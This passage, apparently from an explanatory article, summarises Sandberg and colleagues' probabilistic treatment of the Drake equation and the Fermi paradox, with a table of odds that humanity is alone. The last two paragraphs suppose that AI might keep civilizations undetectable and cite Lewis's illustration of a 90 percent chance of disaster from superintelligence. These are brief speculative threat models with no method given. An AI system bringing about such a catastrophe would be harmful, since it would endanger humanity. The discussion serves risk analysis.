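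Sandberg and colleagues gave each term in the actual equation a range that reflects current knowledge. The widest by far is for the rate at which life begins, which has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so a typical error could be a factor of 10⁵⁰. The resulting average is 27 million civilizations per galaxy because the optimistic combinations are so large, but the median is 0.32. In a separate calculation, they recombined other researchers' published estimates. They also worked out how different kinds of silence should change their own result.

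| Basis of the estimate | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges, before considering the silence | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide civilization found by the Ĝ survey | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

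The silence reduces the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median estimate for a civilization's lifetime by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the improbable step is probably in the past, and that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct. They note that the paradox would remain largely unresolved even if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves. Their range for lifetimes runs from 100 years to ten billion, with a probability of about four percent for Garrett's 100 to 200 years.

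Their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about past steps were less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of intelligent civilizations that become detectable were radically uncertain. They let that fraction vary only between 0.01 and 1. Someone who thinks AI might keep all but one in a billion civilizations from becoming detectable would reject that range and have more reason to worry about the future, but would still need an argument for such an extreme number.

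AI could also be very dangerous without contributing to the silence. Lewis supposes that a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and that a civilization has a one in ten chance of safely getting through the arrival of superintelligence. The galaxy would then be silent because intelligent life almost never arose, but humanity would still face a 90 percent chance of disaster.
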